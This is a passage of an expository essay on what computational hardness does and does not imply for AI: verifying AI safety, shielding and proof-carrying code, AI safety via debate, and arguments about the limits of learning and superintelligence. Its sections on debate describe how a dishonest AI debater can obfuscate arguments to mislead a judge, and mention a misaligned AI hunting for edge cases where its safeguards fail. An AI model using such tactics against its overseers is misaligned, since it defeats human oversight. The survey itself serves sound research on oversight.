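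The difficulty depends on how the person choosing receives the values. If a table lists the value of every salad, it has about a billion entries, and finding the largest takes time proportional to the table's length, which is polynomial in the size of the input. If a short formula supplies the values, the problem becomes NP-hard, because the formula can encode a 3-SAT list by giving a salad the value 1 if it satisfies the list and 0 otherwise.

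Stenseke concludes from such results, and from some undecidability results, that "perfect moral machines are impossible". That is plausible if "perfect" means finding the best act in every possible case, but people can't do that either. Stenseke also describes a quicker method, which in the salad example is to choose every ingredient that tastes good by itself. This takes a single pass along the salad bar and gives a decent salad. Stenseke reasonably asks whether a decent choice would be good enough in a matter of life and death. Still, an AI system could count as aligned without finding the best act, for instance if it avoided forbidden acts and asked for guidance in doubtful cases.

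Following written principles raises a similar problem, because the principles can be ambiguous. In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, Young (2025) gives each ambiguous term two possible meanings and adds rules about which meanings can go together. Deciding whether some choice of meanings obeys all the rules is 3-SAT with terms in place of variables, so it is NP-complete.

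Young infers that an AI system that answers quickly cannot have checked its principles completely. But NP-hardness sets no minimum time for any particular set of principles. Young's example has three terms, "helpful", "honest" and "privacy", and five of the eight combinations of meanings satisfy the rules. Each rule links only two terms, so the example is a case of 2-satisfiability, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time. A developer could also check the principles once, before deployment, instead of having the system check them for every answer.

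### "Not solvable", and systems built for checking

Großmann (2026) argues more broadly, in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, that nobody can reliably build or certify a system that meets a stated target across open-ended use. Computational limits on verification are only part of the argument. Großmann also argues that monitors miss harmful behaviour, training rewards imperfect stand-ins for what people want, useful knowledge overlaps with harmful knowledge, and rare failures add up. By Yao's figures, a system that makes a thousand decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions would fail about every 11.6 days.

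Großmann concedes that the complexity theorems, including Agarwal's and Yao's, are "general worst-case results" and do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. Großmann still defends using them because a general guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases. Yao similarly argues that a capable, misaligned AI would search for the edge cases where its safeguards fail.

Both defences concern the worst inputs to a system, whereas the hardness theorems concern the systems that are hardest to check. A proof that one system is safe on all inputs already covers every edge case the AI could find. Hard-to-check systems become a serious concern if someone, perhaps an AI designing its successor, has a reason to build one. Some of the theorems also rest on cryptographic assumptions, which make typical instances hard as well as the worst ones.

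One of Großmann's examples shows that a hardness classification can be a poor guide to difficulty in practice. Linear temporal logic describes behaviour over time, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Checking a finite system against a condition in this logic is PSPACE-complete. Yet engineers have applied such methods to hardware and software for decades, as Yao acknowledges. The standard algorithm takes time exponential in the length of the condition, which is usually short, but only linear in the number of states in the system.

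Developers can also choose to build systems that they can verify. In Agarwal's example, people trust a sorting program because they can prove that it sorts every list, not because it has sorted many lists correctly. The options Yao lists include limiting a system's capability so that verification stays feasible.

A verifier for such systems can be sound without being complete. When it cannot reach a verdict, it returns "unknown", and the developer treats that as a rejection and tries another design. Gumbau Mezquita describes two such arrangements. In shielding, a simple monitor blocks any action outside the rules it can check. In proof-carrying code, the AI must attach a proof of safety to each action for a fast checker to examine. Both arrangements block some harmless actions whose safety is too complicated to express or prove.

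Hardness theorems don't make certification impossible, because developers can choose a design that can be verified. But it is unknown how much capability would be lost, and nobody has shown that a fully verifiable system could do the work of a large language model. Großmann also objects that proposals to combine a verifier with a mathematical model of the world depend on the model's accuracy.

### Letting an untrusted AI make the case

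Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor has to be as capable as the system it checks, so the supervisor needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. Proof-carrying code is a counterexample, because a proof checker can be a small, fixed program that contains almost no information about the system and only confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones. An untrusted AI can do the hard work of finding the proof.

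Checking a proof of safety fails if the proof is too long to read. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. In its formal model, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. Those problems include deciding whether a network is safe, even when no short proof exists.

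Two debaters can help a judge check a long computation. Suppose debater A claims a computation of $2^{300}$ steps ends in "yes". The computation uses little memory, so A can write down the full memory contents at the halfway point. If the final answer is "no", at least one half of A's account is false, and debater B picks a false half to challenge. A then states the memory contents in the middle of that half, and B chooses again. After 300 rounds a single step remains, which the judge can check. An optimal B can always expose a false claim this way, while a true claim survives every challenge.

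The judge's work is easy because the debaters do the hard computation. A has to know the state of the memory after $2^{299}$ steps, and B has to know which half is false, but real AI systems do not have unlimited computing power.

A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the honest debater can't find the false one, even if both know that it exists. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes this "obfuscated arguments problem", which arose in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020. A 2024 protocol avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, but this loses the main advantage of debate, which is that the judge has to examine only a small part of the argument.

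Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead give the debaters different jobs. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns each one a probability. The prover must then argue that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. In a code review, for example, it can assign low probabilities to claims about a suspicious program without locating the bug, and the prover has to answer with evidence such as tests.

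An estimator can provably choose probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the true ones, using not much more computation than the prover does. A dishonest prover therefore loses on average, even with an obfuscated argument. An honest prover can win, but only with a *stable* argument, meaning one in which small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not greatly change the probability of the main claim. An argument that needs all of 100 independent steps to be right is unstable. If the estimator gives each step 99% instead of 100%, the probability that all of them hold falls to about 37%. The protocol may reject such an argument even when it is correct, so it gives up some completeness to protect against false claims.

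An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities. Three of its authors found an error in that version's main theorem, so the July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

The theorem also assumes that the right answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that someone with access to human judgement could check within a set number of steps. The protocol doesn't help with a safe network that has no such proof. The formal model treats human judgements as correct. The protection against a dishonest prover holds only on average over the training questions, so a prover could still win on a rare question where a mistake would be catastrophic.

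## Arguments that hardness limits what AI can learn or do

Some researchers use hardness theorems to argue that nobody will build a human-level AI system, at least by training it on data. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt at a proof. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, so a machine could reproduce it in principle. But they claim that finding the right program from examples of human behaviour would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may look like a human mind but is not like one.

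### Learning to behave like a person

The argument starts with a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as they like of a situation and what a person did in it. The examples contain no errors, and Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues call the engineer's task AI-by-Learning. Given the examples and a size limit K, the engineer must find a program A of at most K bits that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

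$$\Pr_{s}\left[A(s)\in B_s\right] \ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\varepsilon(n).$$

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains the behaviours people might show in that situation. The fraction is the score random guessing would get. Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be very small, but for large n each must stay above $1/n^d$ for some fixed d.

Suppose each situation takes 1,000 bits to describe, and people might show four of 16 possible behaviours in it. Random guessing is right 25% of the time. With d = 2, a program passes if it is right 25.0001% of the time, and the learning method needs to find such a program in only one of a million attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately chose such a weak requirement because they reason that if even this task is intractable, engineers with messy data and higher ambitions must face a harder one.

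### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Each example is a string of n bits with a label, 0 or 1. The solver also receives a size limit k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly.
- **Chance:** no program of at most k bits, however slow, is right with probability above $\tfrac12 + 2^{-n^c}$, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

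For n = 1,000 and c = ½, the advantage allowed in the Chance case is about one in three billion. The two cases are very different, but the solver is given only the examples. To recognise the Perfect case, it has to find evidence that a good program exists among roughly $2^k$ candidates.

Suppose someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could run it on the Perfect-vs-Chance examples, treating the strings as situations, the labels as behaviours and k as the size limit. They would test the resulting program on new examples, repeat the process many times and keep the best program. In the Perfect case a good program exists, so the method would eventually find one that clearly beats chance. In the Chance case no program of the permitted size can do that. They could therefore tell which case holds from the best program's score.

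If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, three million attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Measuring an advantage of one in a million takes on the order of a trillion new examples per attempt. These numbers are impractical, but the number of attempts grows only as $n^2$ and the number of examples per attempt as $n^4$, and the proof requires only that growth be polynomial.

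Because this procedure is randomised, the contradiction requires assuming that no polynomial-time randomised algorithm with a small chance of error can solve every problem in NP. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP but also widely believed. Van Rooij and colleagues call the result the Ingenia theorem.

They then apply it to existing AI. They argue that because companies built today's systems in a feasible amount of time, those systems cannot have solved AI-by-Learning and must be "wrong in exponentially many situations". By their argument, a system that seems human has not faced a hard enough test. Engineers also could not build a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

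However, a program can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right nearly always. There are $2^{1000}$ situations of 1,000 bits, so a program that errs once in a billion errs in about $2^{970}$ of them. The low bar also makes the conclusion hard to reconcile with experience. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, and it correctly predicts the next token in human writing far more often than the one time in 50,257 expected by chance. Writing is only one kind of human behaviour, but van Rooij and colleagues extend their argument to language and other broad abilities.

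### Whose behaviour the theorem is about

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the problem with van Rooij and colleagues' proof to the distribution of its examples. They introduce AI-by-Learning with examples drawn from human behaviour, but their proof allows any distribution that a polynomial-time algorithm can sample. A method that learns from human behaviour might fail on the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the reduction fails. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn *every* such distribution, which leaves open whether human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

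Guerzhoy illustrates the point by replacing human behaviour with image classification in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof would still hold, since it uses no facts about people, yet neural networks have learned to classify those photographs. The proof would also hold for a trivial task, such as learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The result is therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of the engineer's real task. Dr. Ingenia has better data than any real engineer, but also has to cope with distributions that no real engineer will meet.

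Van Rooij and colleagues restrict the distributions to those that an algorithm can sample efficiently, but this excludes very little. It still allows data in which people mostly utter meaningless strings or play chess without regard to the rules. Actual human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learning method can use.

Such a built-in preference for some patterns over others is called an inductive bias. Early successes on ImageNet used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, so a pattern learned in one corner carries over to the others. A filter covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, whereas a node connected to every value in a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528. This bias suits photographs but would be useless on arbitrary data. Nobody knows whether an equally good bias exists for human behaviour in general, and Guerzhoy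 does not claim that one does.

One might repair the argument by finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. People with pen and paper can carry out complicated algorithms, including ones that encrypt messages. But if the training examples include the intermediate steps, learning may become easy, and a system may already have learned the algorithm from published code. If the examples leave out a secret key, predicting the encrypted message may be impossible, but another person without the key could not predict it either, so failing would not make a machine less human.

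The size limit is a further weakness. The Chance case rules out only programs of at most k bits, so the reduction fails if the learner may return a program much larger than the smallest one that works, and engineers have no reason to insist on the smallest. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that if NP problems were easy on average, a polynomial-time method could learn to predict any sequence that an efficient randomised program generates. Perfect-vs-Chance could still be intractable then, because its hardness is worst-case, so the Ingenia theorem does not rule out fast learning of human behaviour. Most theorists doubt that NP problems are easy on average, but mainly because they believe that secure cryptography exists.

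Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest repeat the original conclusion without answering the objection. They write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI. They grant that AI systems may predict or imitate people on well-defined tasks, but deny that these systems can match the generality of human thought, in which any belief can be brought to bear on any new problem.

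There is a good reason for their advice to psychologists not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind, and it does not depend on the theorem. People could predict the tides from tables long before anyone could explain them, and even an accurate table of human responses would likewise not explain how people think.

Superhuman results also do not directly refute van Rooij and colleagues, because a system that proves theorems no mathematician could prove is not reproducing human behaviour. In the formal problem, an answer outside $B_s$ counts as a mistake even if it is better than anything a person would produce.

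### Human minds as a product of physics

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts doubts about language models by the kind of limit they assume. Human-level language might be impossible for any computer, or possible only with an infeasible amount of computation. A model might be unable to represent it, or unable to learn it from the available data. It is also possible that producing language is not computation at all. Many familiar doubts are about learning. For instance, critics who argue that language models lack a model of the world rarely show that a large network could not represent one, so their claim is best read as saying that a network will not learn one from text alone.

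The paper also presents a dilemma for anyone who thinks physical processes produced human beings. Suppose producing creatures with human-level language is intractable if P ≠ NP. Since such creatures exist, either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such a coincidence, and suggests that sceptics who assume P ≠ NP may be begging the question.

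*A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic*, a LessWrong post on a different subject, points to a gap in this reasoning. It argues that evolution's success with the proteins found in living things does not show that protein folding is easy in general. Evolution had billions of years, tested enormous numbers of organisms in parallel, and kept only what worked. It may have found minds the same way. By a rough estimate, $10^{40}$ cells have lived on Earth, so a search that was feasible for evolution could still be far beyond any company.

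But $10^{40}$ is only about $2^{133}$, and evolution could not have completed a blind search of $2^{300}$ possibilities. The dilemma therefore counts against the claim that producing a human mind takes truly exponential effort. It gives much less reason to doubt P ≠ NP, because the appearance of humans on Earth is a single case, and Guerzhoy's own objection to the Ingenia theorem also applies.

### P ≠ NP as a ceiling on superintelligence

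A broader claim is that if P differs from NP, even a superintelligence could not solve some problems, and this would limit its abilities, or its capacity to improve itself. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a post on an investor's blog, Adams (2026) argues that predictions of AI catastrophe rest on intuitions about "intelligence", a word with no technical definition. Adams considers computational hardness a firmer basis for judging what AI can do.

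Hardness has a precise definition and practical consequences. For instance, no amount of self-improvement will make exhaustive search over 300 variables practical.

Computational hardness limits what AI can do, but it is much harder to say where that limit lies. People face the same limit, and we cannot infer from P ≠ NP how far below it they are. A superintelligence could do much more with the same hardware by finding better algorithms, accepting approximate answers or choosing a different problem. Self-improvement is possible without finding the best design, since each new system only has to be better than the last.

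Gwern Branwen argued against the idea that hardness puts a ceiling on AI in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. In a Hacker News discussion of the essay, one commenter gave linear programming and the travelling salesman problem as examples of problems that are NP-hard in the worst case but much easier on average. Linear programming is a mistaken example, since polynomial-time algorithms solve it. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of places, is a better one. It is NP-hard, but researchers have found a provably shortest tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip.

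The same commenter wondered why robots struggle to handle objects in cluttered surroundings when animals do it all the time. A problem's complexity class is evidently a poor guide to which abilities AI will acquire first.

### Proof search and the mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of how much hardness limits AI, because finding proofs is hard in general. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete, with the proof as the certificate. Without the length limit, the problem is undecidable for any set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic.

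Dean and Naibo argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* that AI will not change the fact that settling significant open questions in mathematics is inherently difficult. They reason that discovering proofs is a central aim of the field, and that deciding in general what follows from a set of axioms is either undecidable or extremely complex. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in the 1970s that even a theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication contains infinitely many statements whose shortest proofs or refutations are too long to be practical.

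Dean and Naibo acknowledged that mathematicians care about particular statements, not all possible ones, so enough successes by computers could make their argument obsolete. They saw little sign of this when they wrote. Computers had mostly succeeded by something close to brute force, on questions that can be settled by finding one suitable object. Many famous questions concern every whole number, and checking cases one at a time can never prove that a statement holds for all of them. Dean and Naibo knew of no significant question of that kind that automated methods had resolved. They judged significance by lists such as the Millennium Problems, seven problems with a million-dollar prize for each.

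Other experts had similar expectations. In June 2026, Fortnow described in *Computational Complexity* a "huge chasm" between the combinatorial conjectures AI was then settling and the Millennium Problems. Three months later, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The proof has been checked by computer, and Live Science reported the result in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

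A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about the divisors of every whole number, so brute force cannot prove it.

These successes were part of a wider pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so AI was not simply searching for counterexamples.

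The theorems that Dean and Naibo cite are still true, but their argument was weak where it moved from the general problem to the questions mathematicians actually ask. Those questions are not a random sample of all statements. They often become famous because related results and partial proofs suggest that someone could settle them, and a system that has learned from earlier mathematics can use the same clues.

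Still, 68 of the 100 problems remained open, and some may have no proof short enough for anyone to find. Fortnow cautioned in June that for every AI proof there were hundreds of problems on which AI had made no progress. The 2026 results are strong evidence against a limit near human ability, but they don't show whether there is a higher one.

### When a particular problem turns out to be easier

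AI has also reduced confidence that certain problems are hard. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

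Five days earlier, Anthropic had published a new quantum algorithm, found by one of its models, for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which lies between polynomial and exponential. For example, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is quasi-polynomial, and for n = 1,000 it is about $10^{30}$, compared with $10^{301}$ for $2^n$. The *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the algorithm does not break the new US encryption standards based on lattices, but the panel expects the attack to improve.

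None of this weakens any NP-hardness theorem, because nobody has shown that the problems cryptographers commonly rely on are NP-hard. Factoring, for example, can be posed as the question "does this number have a prime factor below m?" The full list of prime factors proves the answer either way, so the problem is in both NP and coNP. If it were also NP-hard, NP would equal coNP, so it probably isn't NP-hard. Someone could therefore find a fast way to factor large numbers without making 3-SAT any easier.

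Results from cryptography matter more for claims about what AI can learn. A learner that could predict a cipher's output without the key would have broken the cipher. The best evidence that some functions are unlearnable, even by a learner allowed to use a large program, is that nobody has broken the ciphers built from them.
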